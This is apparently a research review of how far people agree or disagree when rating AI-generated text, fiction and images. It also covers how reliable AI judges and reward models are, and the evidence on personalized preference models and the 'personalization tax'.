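| Sentence by annotator | 22.9% | A rater's reaction to one sentence, across all eight models |
| Sentence | 7.3% | Sentences whose emojis everyone rated higher or lower |
| Residual | 32.6% | Reactions to particular emojis, mixed with noise |

The remaining 8% or so presumably comes from differences between models that depend on the sentence or the rater.

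The three raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, but such differences in generosity are no argument for personalization.

The sentence shares alone give a rough beholder index of 0.76 (22.9 / (22.9 + 7.3)), close to the 0.74 for abstract paintings in Vienna. But this index describes reactions to the sentences, not to the emojis. A rater who thinks no emoji can express a certain sentence will mark down all eight models, which gives a developer no reason to show her different emojis. Tastes for particular emojis would be a reason, but they are mostly in the residual and can't be separated from noise because nobody rated the same emojis twice.

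One difference in taste is visible even without repeat ratings, because it recurs over hundreds of sentences. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while the number of emojis made little or no difference to the other two. The average ratings hide this difference, because they put the models that used the most emojis at the top even though only one of the three raters clearly favored emojis.

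The raters disagreed so much about the models that the overall ranking means little. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases (the paper's abstract wrongly says all three). A conventional test found differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that treated the raters as a sample from a larger population found none.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking of the models would take 27 raters, and that with three, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 seems optimistic, because the models' average scores differed less than would be expected from the raters' disagreements alone, so there may be no shared ranking to find.

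### Judging the same response twice

The most direct test of whether people repeat their own judgments is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

They preferred the same reply as before 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but there were so few pairs that this gap could be due to chance. The test is a little strict, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change.

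People who often change their minds are hard to predict. If they waver equally on every pair, repeating a choice 68% of the time means picking their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time. If they are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, it would be right only 68% of the time. HUMAINE's 66% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it. Data from ten people judging a different kind of comparison can't show which, but this inconsistency could plausibly explain much of what Prolific's predictors miss.

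Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) studied PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same short reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

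The researchers examined 44 large inconsistencies in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as cases with no real preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. Four of the remaining inconsistencies looked like careless mistakes, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled view.

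Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these proportions do not show how often raters lack a preference. They also report that every inconsistent rating of a generic message came from a rater with no real preference. That result is partly circular, because they judged from the message's content whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

The harm ratings collected by Li and colleagues include prompts that have the same meaning in different words. The same person rated such prompts within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

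Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, usually to a more harmful one, because the more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the average too permissive. Another possibility is that people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. If so, a filter meant to remove noise would also remove lenient raters, and the developer would be choosing a stricter standard without realizing it. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so recruiting raters by those traits wouldn't prevent it.

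People may be more consistent when they describe AI text than when they say which text they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), participants rated how similar two AI responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when they later saw the same pair in reverse order.

### Facts, medical answers and advice

Most studies of AI text use statistics such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha to report how much raters agree. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, these statistics do not rise just because a study has more raters.

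Agreement is high when raters can check an AI answer against a known correct one. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), people who did this reached a kappa above 0.6. This does not show that they would agree without an answer key.

Doctors agree less about medical answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors about whether AI responses met particular criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all the judgments were positive, and two doctors answering at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

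Differences in strictness between doctors explained 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to doctors' reactions to particular cases and to noise. But their analysis had no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% also includes differences in answer quality that the doctors agreed about.

The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, but disagreement was no more likely than usual when medical knowledge itself was uncertain. A chatbot could therefore avoid some disputed answers by asking the patient a clarifying question first, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

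*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that a single rating of an AI's interpretation of a person's remarks had a reliability of about 0.5, leaving out differences in how strict the raters were. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the men's faces in Vienna and 0.19 for the abstract paintings.

People agreed much less about management advice. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts correlated at only 0.158 on average. But most scores were close to the maximum, so the experts may have agreed that nearly all the advice was good and differed only over small distinctions.

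### Fiction

How much readers agree about fiction depends heavily on who they are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by AI and human writers. The trained readers agreed moderately with one another on style and quality, while the general readers barely agreed. When the AI models worked only from a prompt, trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, but general readers thought the AI passages were better written. A representative panel would therefore favour the AI passages, while a panel of Hume's practised critics would favour the human ones.

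Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, also found a difference between experts and other readers. They combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and modelled which text features best predicted each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion.

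However, the experts and the non-experts judged different stories and answered different questions. A feature can only predict preferences if it varies among the stories a person reads, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the datasets rather than the readers. The AI stories also came from much older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 1.3.

People also disagree about more recent AI stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers each compared 60 pairs of AI stories, one by a model that reasons before writing and one by a model that does not. Their agreement was only slightly above chance. They chose the reasoning model's story 55% of the time overall, but one reader chose it 80% of the time and another 37%. If all seven had the same 55% preference, nearly all their individual figures would have been within 13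 points of it. At least some of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between readers, and at least one reader tended to prefer the other model's stories.

The table ranks tasks by the agreement between two raters. The statistics are not identical, so small differences mean little.

| Task | Raters | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers to a key | Recruited annotators | over 0.6 | *Flaw or Artifact?* |
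| Style of fiction | Trained readers | 0.58 | *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* |
| Interpretations of remarks | Human raters | 0.49–0.55 | *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* |
| Quality of fiction | Trained readers | 0.41 | *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* |
| Medical answers | Doctors | about 0.36 (converted) | Borgohain and Mariathas |
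| Emojis for a sentence | Bangla speakers | 0.17–0.18 | Sadab and Sakhawat |
| Management advice | Experts | 0.16 | *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* |
| Style of fiction | General readers | 0.10 | *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* |
| Quality of fiction | General readers | 0.08 | *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* |
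| Better of two AI stories | Seven readers | 0.07 | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* |

The table doesn't include AI-written jokes, which would be worth testing in the same way. Its low figures don't by themselves support personalization, because none of these studies measured how much of the disagreement would recur.

### How AI judges handle disagreement

Developers increasingly replace human raters with reward models or with AI judges, which are language models that score or compare responses. Jiang and colleagues compared scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges with people's average ratings. The scores correlated substantially less with people's ratings for responses of similar quality and for responses that people disagreed about.

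Some of that fall is automatic, because even small errors in a model's scores will scramble the order of responses whose average ratings are nearly the same. Responses that divide people also tend to have middling averages, so small errors scramble their order too. But the result still matters, because training can turn a small error in the scores into a model that gives everybody the same answer.

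An earlier paper, *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), found a similar weakness. A reward model's predictions correlated with human preferences at 0.80 for questions with one correct answer, but at 0.57 for questions with several. Three annotators estimated those preferences by guessing how many people out of ten would prefer each response. Such guesses may be inaccurate, since the women in Vienna were poor at guessing other people's taste in art. The reward model is also old now.

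AI judges can make it look as if people agree much more than they do. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, readers chose the reasoning model's story 55% of the time, but the AI judge favoured it in 59 of 60 pairs. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave the same verdict on research ideas 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people.

An AI judge can still estimate the average well. For the management advice, its scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' average, while a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the others (if the experts' scores were about equally spread). This is a fairer comparison than the correlation of 0.158 between individual experts, because both figures measure agreement with an average. But we can't tell from the judge's match with the average who disagrees with that average.

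Individual choices are harder to predict. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested an AI judge and existing reward models on pairs where people had called one reply much better. Even with access to the user's stored information, the judge predicted the choice about 60% of the time and the reward models 59%. People repeated their own choices on such pairs 74% of the time.

AI judges are inconsistent too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on a test of chatbot replies, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Newer judges seem steadier. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the ideas, and Claude Opus 4.8 kept at least 80%. The tasks were different, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the models. A steadier judge also isn't necessarily fairer,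 because it may just apply one taste more consistently.

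## How much do people agree about images made by AI?

People agree to some extent about AI-generated images, since a model with no information about a user can predict roughly two thirds of that person's choices between two of them. Some of their disagreement is lasting taste, because a person's past choices help predict later ones. Nobody can yet say how much, since none of the main studies reports a beholder index for AI-generated images.

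### A dataset of generated images

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents PAMELA, a dataset for studying individual taste. It contains 5,077 images from two recent image generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Of these, 1,977 resemble artworks and 3,100 resemble photographs, with subjects such as architecture, food and film scenes. About 200 people rated an average of 365 images each on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Each image had about 15 raters, for a total of roughly 70,000 ratings.

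People gave each image a single rating, with instructions to consider how beautiful it was, how much they liked and preferred it, and how drawn to it they felt. People can agree about one of these and not another, so the ratings may hide some differences.

Maerten and colleagues then trained a model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular image. It receives the image, its prompt, a description of its content and style, and the person's age, gender and other background. For each person in the training data, it also learns a user vector, a list of numbers meant to capture tastes that the person's background doesn't explain. The training data combined PAMELA with an older dataset of artworks and another of photographs.

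A new user has no such vector, so the system borrows one:

1. The new user rates 15 images.
2. The system converts each image into numbers and averages them, giving more weight to images the user rated highly.
3. It finds the five people in the training data whose averages are most similar.
4. It blends their vectors, giving the closest matches the most weight.

A likely weakness of this method is that images the user disliked still count towards the average, though with less weight. With 15 images, the result may therefore depend as much on which images the user happened to see as on which ones they liked.

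### How much of the gain comes from personalization?

In a test on 27 new people and images it had not seen, the predictor correctly picked which of two images a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, the best general model tested, gives each image the same score for everyone and was right 64.3% of the time. The LAION aesthetics predictor, which developers have used to select training images for generators such as Stable Diffusion, was right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

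The two-point lead over HPSv3 may not come from personalization. The PAMELA predictor had also been trained on about 50,000 ratings of images from the same two generators, while HPSv3 had not been trained on these ratings. To separate the two advantages, Maerten and colleagues would need to compare their predictor with an otherwise identical one that ignores the user. They came close by testing versions that each lacked one input, but those results are averages over all three datasets, not just the generated images.

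| Version of the predictor | Correct for people in the training data | Correct for new people |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without demographics | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Without the user vector | 71.2% | 71.9% |

The user vector raised accuracy by about two points for people in the training data but lowered it for new people, so a developer serving new users would do better without it. The researchers still chose the full version because, among the versions with a user vector, its accuracy fell least between known and new people.

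Another result suggests that training on similar images does not explain the whole lead. When the researchers withheld all user information and predicted average preferences, their model beat HPSv3 by only 0.3 points (68.0% against 67.7%). If the training images explained the whole lead, the margin should have been larger. However, this version had learned to rely on user information, so withholding it may have lowered the score.

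The lead also depends on the number of ratings from each new user. With 15 ratings, accuracy was between 66.0% and 66.3%. With 5, 10, 20 or 25, it was between 63.7% and 65.1%, a range that includes HPSv3's score. More ratings should not make the method less accurate, and the researchers chose 15 because it did best on the test data, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

Pairs on which people disagree should be a better test, because a common ranking has to be wrong for somebody. The predictor was right on these pairs 61.4% of the time for people in the training data and 55.2% for new people. Maerten and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but a common ranking can also beat 50%. If ten people judge a pair and split seven to three, a ranking that sides with the majority is right 70% of the time. The 61.4% is therefore hard to interpret without HPSv3's score on the same pairs.

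Many of the errors were on pairs the person had rated almost equally. When the researchers left out pairs rated less than about one step apart on the slider, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 improved almost as much, which suggests that most people could agree on the winner in many of the remaining pairs.

### A clearer comparison with more data per person

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that PAMELA lacks. It covers 631 users from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's choices between two AI images. Its model gives each image 50 scores, derived from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood, and represents a user's preference as a weighted sum of those scores.

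The model correctly predicted 77.1% of choices it had not seen when it used separate weights for each user, compared with 69.5% when it used one set of weights for everyone. Both versions learned from the same images, so better training data can't explain the gap. Separate weights raised accuracy by between 5.5 and 7.9 points, whether users had supplied few choices or many.

This is good evidence that some disagreement about AI images is lasting, even though nobody judged a pair twice. If people differed only through noise, weights learned from some of a person's choices would not help to predict the others. But repeated prompts may have inflated the gain. If a person's pairs for the same prompt were split between the training and test sets, the model could have learned what they wanted from that prompt rather than their general taste.

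The gain is much larger than in PAMELA, probably in part because the model had more data on each user. Most of the 631 users had supplied more than 60 choices for training, while each new person in PAMELA supplied 15 ratings. The users' choices had also helped to shape the 50 scores, so these users were more like the people in PAMELA's training data than like its new users.

### Do people prefer images made for them?

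Predicting ratings is useful to a developer only if it leads to images that people like more. Maerten and colleagues tested whether it does with six people from their training data. A language model repeatedly rewrote 18 prompts, keeping the versions whose images had the highest predicted ratings for one of the six. The team repeated the process using scores from HPSv3 and from Q-Align, another general model. Participants then chose between pairs of images without knowing how the team had made them.

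The scores below use the Elo scale from chess, on which the gap between two scores gives the chance of winning. The last column converts each gap into a percentage.

| Images | Score | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimized for another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| Original, not optimized | 1016 | – |
| Optimized with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
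| Optimized with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

People preferred images made for them to images made for someone else about 54% of the time. That advantage is small, and with only six people it could easily differ in another group. The result is also weak evidence about new users, since the model already had many ratings from all six.

People still preferred images optimized for someone else to the originals, so part of the improvement was shared. The poor results for HPSv3 and Q-Align are therefore not a general argument against optimizing for consensus. Maerten and colleagues report that heavy optimization with these models produced oversaturated images with a generic "AI look". A reward model can predict average preferences fairly well and still lead to poor images when a system searches for the highest possible score.

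Bai and colleagues report a larger effect, with their personalized images beating those from an unmodified generator in 63.0% of comparisons. But GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons, using a profile based on ten of each user's past choices. AI judges have been poor at predicting which text an individual prefers, so this result is weaker evidence than the choices of six real people.

### Can AI predict people's taste better than they can?

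*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports that an AI system predicted people's ratings better than other people did, and better than the same people's own later ratings did. The images were real photographs, so the result applies only indirectly to AI images.

Thirty people in their 20s, 25 of them men, each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A chatbot then asked them 35 questions about their tastes, such as which subjects they liked and what gave them goosebumps. A language model used the answers and ratings to write descriptions of what might matter to each person, and scored how well each description fitted every photograph. The system combined these scores with the output of an ordinary image model that had learned from the person's ratings. It trained on the ratings of 255 photographs and predicted the ratings of the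 other 45.

The system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the ordinary image model alone, an improvement of only 2.3%. For the photographs people loved, those rated 5, the error was 21% smaller on average, though there were only 59 such ratings.

Removing the interviews barely changed the system's average error, which was 0.552 without them, so the interviews added little to the 255 ratings. Abe and colleagues still say the interviews played a crucial role, because without them the system was no longer significantly better than the image model.

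Other people were the worst predictors, even after studying the same 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. Their guesses leaned towards their own tastes. The system and the ordinary image model each beat the best of five human predictors for 22 of the 30 people.

Participants rated the 45 test photographs again more than two weeks later, and these ratings were further from the originals than the system's predictions were. This sounds as if the system knew people better than they knew themselves, but noise could explain it. Suppose each rating is a lasting opinion plus noise. The average squared errors are then

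$$\text{later self} = 2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} \qquad \text{system} = \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} + \sigma^2_{\text{miss}}$$

where the last term is the system's average squared error about the lasting opinion. The person's second rating adds fresh noise and the system's prediction doesn't. The system therefore wins whenever its error about the opinion is smaller than the noise, even though the person makes no such error at all. The ordinary image model beat the later self too. A fairer test would compare the system's predictions with each person's average over several sessions.

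### AI ratings and the average person

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) examines how well AI models approximate average taste when they know nothing about the user. It compares 511 people's beauty ratings of 347 photographs with ratings from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. At least 12 people rated each photograph. Newer models have since replaced all three of the models tested.

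The average AI rating was closer to the human average than individual people's ratings were. This is easy to achieve, because personal taste and noise both move an individual's rating away from the average. When people rated one photograph a point higher than another on average, the AI models tended to do the same, which is more informative. The models scored photographs 1.3 to 1.4 points too high on a nine-point scale, but a constant error like this doesn't affect which image gets the highest rating.

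The AI average predicted one person's rating better than another individual's rating did, but worse than the human average did. A developer who wants a consensus target would therefore do better with a panel of people than with these models.

The models may also reach scores similar to people's for different reasons. Their ratings of awe and beauty were strongly linked, while people's ratings showed no significant link between the two. A model that matches people's average ratings of everyday photographs could therefore fail to match them on images meant to inspire awe, such as fantasy landscapes.

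Even a perfect estimate of the average rating would poorly reflect what some people like. Goree et al. (2025) warn that up to 30% of the rankings in AVA, a widely used photography benchmark based on average ratings, may conflict with a given user's taste.

### Why there is no beholder index yet

Neither Maerten and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues report the repeat ratings needed to calculate a beholder index. The accuracy of their predictions can't replace those ratings, because a model may capture people's shared taste better than their individual taste, or the reverse.

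The table lists the main datasets that record who gave each rating or made each choice.

| Dataset | Type of image | Images | People | People per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | AI-generated | 5,077 | about 200 | 15 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | AI-generated, in pairs | over 2 million | about 5,000 | about 2 |
| PIP | AI-generated | 300,000 | 3,115 | 1 |
| PIGBench | AI-generated | about 400 | 75 | 4 |
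| LAPIS | Artworks | 11,723 | 552 | about 24 |
| PARA | Photographs | 31,220 | 438 | about 25 |
| FLICKR-AES | Photographs | 40,000 | 210 | 5 |
| AADB | Photographs | 10,000 | 190 | 5 |
| REAL-CUR | Photographs from personal albums | 2,871 | 14 | 1 |

The largest collections of AI images have ratings from only one or two people per image, so they are little use for measuring how much people agree. PAMELA is the best suited to this, but it would be much more useful if its raters had judged even some of the images twice. In another study, 129 people, mostly students in Japan and China, rated 12 images twice in each of three categories. According to Higashi, their first and second ratings correlated at about 0.6. However, the artworks in that study came from LAPIS, not from an image generator.

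Individual ratings of photographs seem easier to predict than individual ratings of AI images. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that used ten ratings from each new user and reached correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 with people's own ratings on four sets of photographs. PAMELA's predictor reached 0.45 on AI images with 15 ratings. The methods differ, but PAMELA's predictor also scored lower on AI images (66.3%) than its average over its three datasets (70.6%).

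One possible reason is that photographs vary more in quality than PAMELA's images, which all come from two good generators. If few of those images are plainly bad, there are fewer easy cases for people to agree on. Measured agreement could therefore fall as generators improve, even if people's tastes stay the same.

The results may also depend on who does the rating. The 129 people rated 2,345 of the artworks in LAPIS, and Higashi tested how much 100 ratings from each person improved predictions of their other ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose by 0.12 for the LAPIS raters and by 0.03 for the 129 people. The smaller number of people and ratings in the second group did not explain the difference. A company that tested personalized images on one of these groups could badly misjudge how much the other would benefit.

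## How much does personalization gain, and how much data does it need?

The gain from personalization depends on how much of people's taste is individual and on how well a system can learn that individual part. A system that knew each user's taste perfectly could gain a lot, especially for abstract art. Methods for learning users' tastes often do well on simulated users, but their gains on real people have been much smaller.

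### The gain from picking the best of several outputs

Suppose a system generates n outputs and shows the user one of them. The user's lasting opinion of each output is the sum of a shared part, with variance S, and an individual part, with variance P. Assume the two parts are independent and follow bell curves, and that the system knows the shared part exactly.

If the system picks the output that people like most on average, it makes no use of the individual part, which then averages zero. If it knows the user's whole opinion, it can pick the output with the highest sum. The expected improvements over a random pick are

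$$\text{common} = m_n\sqrt{S} \qquad \text{personal} = m_n\sqrt{S+P} \qquad \frac{\text{personal}}{\text{common}} = \sqrt{\frac{S+P}{S}}$$

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve (about 1.03 for four draws). More candidates increase both improvements but leave their ratio unchanged. With the Vienna variances (S = 0.460 and P = 1.342 for artworks, 1.179 and 0.677 for faces), the ratio is 1.98 for artworks and 1.25 for faces.

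A real system can only estimate the individual part. If its estimate correlates at ρ with the true value, and the system scales the estimate down to allow for uncertainty, P in the formula becomes ρ²P. A correlation of 0.5 leaves a quarter of P, and the ratios fall to 1.32 and 1.07.

The table applies this to a choice among four items on the seven-point scale. It also shows how often the system would correctly predict which of two items a person rates higher, which is how most studies report accuracy. This accuracy is ½ + arcsin(√q)/π, where q is the share of the variance in ratings, including noise, that the system can predict.

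| What the system knows | Artworks: points above a random pick | Faces: points above a random pick | Artworks: pairs correct | Faces: pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average opinion | 0.70 | 1.12 | 64% | 75% |
| The average and a weak estimate of the user's taste (ρ = 0.5) | 0.92 | 1.20 | 69% | 77% |
| The user's whole lasting opinion | 1.38 | 1.40 | 83% | 85% |

A system that treats a poor estimate as the user's real taste, instead of scaling it down, can do worse than one that ignores the user. Suppose its estimates vary as much as real tastes do and have a correlation of 0.25 with them. Its improvement over a random pick would then be 13% smaller than the common choice's for artworks and 9% smaller for faces.

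These figures are only an illustration. The researchers in Vienna chose items that varied widely, but answers to one prompt may differ much less. Real reward models also estimate the shared part with error, and ratings can't go above 7. A ratio of 1.98 means about twice the improvement over a random pick, not twice the satisfaction.

The basic result doesn't depend on bell curves. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a game in which a player picks one of two responses and scores a point if a randomly drawn user prefers it. If z is the probability that a given user prefers the first response, then

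$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z, 1-z)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[z],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z])$$

The left side is the best expected score if the player knows who the user is before choosing, and the right side is the best expected score without knowing. In the earlier 60/40 example, knowing the user raises the score from 0.6 to 1 if preferences are firm, but leaves it at 0.6 if every user is wavering.

### Shared features with personal weights

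Barreto and colleagues use the design described earlier, with shared base scores (they call them reward features) and personal weights. Training happens in two stages:

1. The system learns the features from many raters' choices, along with each rater's weights.
2. For a new user, it freezes the features and fits only the weights, a simple statistical problem that takes few examples.

The system has to learn the features from data that records who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues also tried fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled model, and this did no better than the pooled model alone. A developer who discards rater identities therefore can't easily add personalization later.

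They also derived a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. With many raters, the limit is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

for m raters who make n choices each. W measures how much the model's error varies between one person's choices, B measures how much its average error varies between people, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. More choices from the same raters reduce only the W term. To reduce the effect of B, a developer needs more raters.

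If a developer can collect 10,000 choices and W equals B, the limit is about seven times lower with 10,000 raters making one choice each than with 100 raters making 100 each. But one choice is too little to learn a rater's weights, so in practice the best number per rater is probably higher. A dataset in which five contractors supply half the data is a poor basis for both personalization and a consensus target.

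Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users, who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. It adapted well with 30 choices, and further choices improved it only slightly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance, although both models are now old.

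### Prototypes and uncertain users

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. For example, a user might be 70% a prototype that likes brief answers and 30% one that likes detail. In one version of the model, the mixture defines an ideal response, and other responses score higher the closer they are to it. For a new user, the system has to learn only the proportions.

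Their theory separates two sources of error for new users. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on the extra error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

Here K is the number of prototypes, D is the number of dimensions used to describe responses, N is the number of people in the training data, and m is now the number of choices from the new user. Quadrupling m would halve the second term but leave the first unchanged. The model also can't represent someone whose taste isn't a mixture of the prototypes, such as a user whose preference for brevity is stronger than any prototype's.

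In one experiment, PAL predicted new users' choices between summaries with 91.6% accuracy after ten examples, compared with 55.4% for a pooled model. The test was easy because it used a version of the data in which one group always prefers the longer summary and the other always prefers the shorter one, so a single choice would in principle reveal a user's group.

On people's real choices in the Pick-a-Pic dataset, PAL could beat the best existing model with only one prototype, which means treating everyone alike. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions and a few very active contributors made the data too uniform. But Bai and colleagues got better results on the same dataset by giving users separate weights, which suggests that the data does contain individual differences in taste.

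A system with little data should also account for its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's taste as a bell curve instead of a single point. The curve is wide if the user has made few choices or if those choices conflict. The system compares the curve with a set of shared preference styles to work out how much weight each style should get for that user, and uncertain scores have less influence on training. Such methods are called variational, after the statistical technique they use to estimate the curves.

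### Why simulated users flatter the methods

Much of the evidence comes from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), which uses simulated users. Each user is a randomly weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models, and a single setting controls how diverse the users are. Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to depict human behaviour accurately.

Lee and colleagues tested several methods on these users and on two datasets of real people's choices. The figures are the percentages of choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over people in the training data and new people. VPL is an earlier variational method.

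| Users | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 90.4 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Simulated, nearly alike | 94.7 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 96.6 |
| Real, summaries of Reddit posts | 60.9 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Real, chatbot replies (PRISM) | 60.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 |

The new method gained 4.9 points over the pooled model on the most diverse simulated users, but only 1.7 to 2.0 points on real people. VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled model even on simulated users with very diverse preferences. When Lee and colleagues removed either of two training components from the new method, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model's.

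Simulated users are easier to learn about than real people, partly because they never change their minds, while real people often do. It also helps that each user's tastes in *PersonalLLM* are a weighted average of shared scores, which is exactly what Lee and colleagues' model assumes. Real people may react to a particular response in a way that no shared score can capture.

### Gains and costs across three datasets

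*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with deliberately opposed preferences about expertise, detail and style. Personal-LLM uses eight reward models as its users. TL;DR contains five real annotators' choices between summaries. The table gives the accuracy of five of the methods when trained on the most data.

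| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| A separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| A shared model with a learned code for each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| A prompt with the user's most similar past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |

On P-SOUPS, the opposed preferences cancelled out, so the pooled model did no better than chance and the best personalized model gained 37 points. On TL;DR, only the learned code clearly helped, by four points, while separate models and GPO did worse than the pooled model.

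Dong and colleagues attribute the small gains on TL;DR to low disagreement, but this doesn't quite fit their own figures. At least 30% of the annotators went against the majority on 27% of the TL;DR pairs, while only 16% of the Personal-LLM pairs were this divided. The gains may instead have been small because much of the disagreement on TL;DR was noise. Dong and colleagues could not measure how consistent the TL;DR annotators were, whereas the simulated users in Personal-LLM were perfectly consistent.

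The models also had a lot left to learn about what the annotators had in common. The majority's choice matched each annotator's own choice 81–87% of the time, while the best model reached only 68%. The majority's figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's vote counts towards the majority. For these summaries, a better estimate of the annotators' shared preferences could help more than personalization.

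Average accuracy can hide which users benefit from personalization. One of the eight Personal-LLM users disagreed with the majority on two thirds of the pairs. The pooled model predicted 35% of that user's choices correctly, worse than a coin toss. The shared model with learned codes was the most accurate on average, but it reached 57% for this user, compared with 71% for a separate model and 81% for GPO.

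Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax" because training on users' preferences made reward models worse at recognizing safe and well-reasoned answers. Their starting model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning.

| Training data | Safety: pooled | Safety: separate models | Reasoning: pooled | Reasoning: separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| Personal-LLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
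| TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

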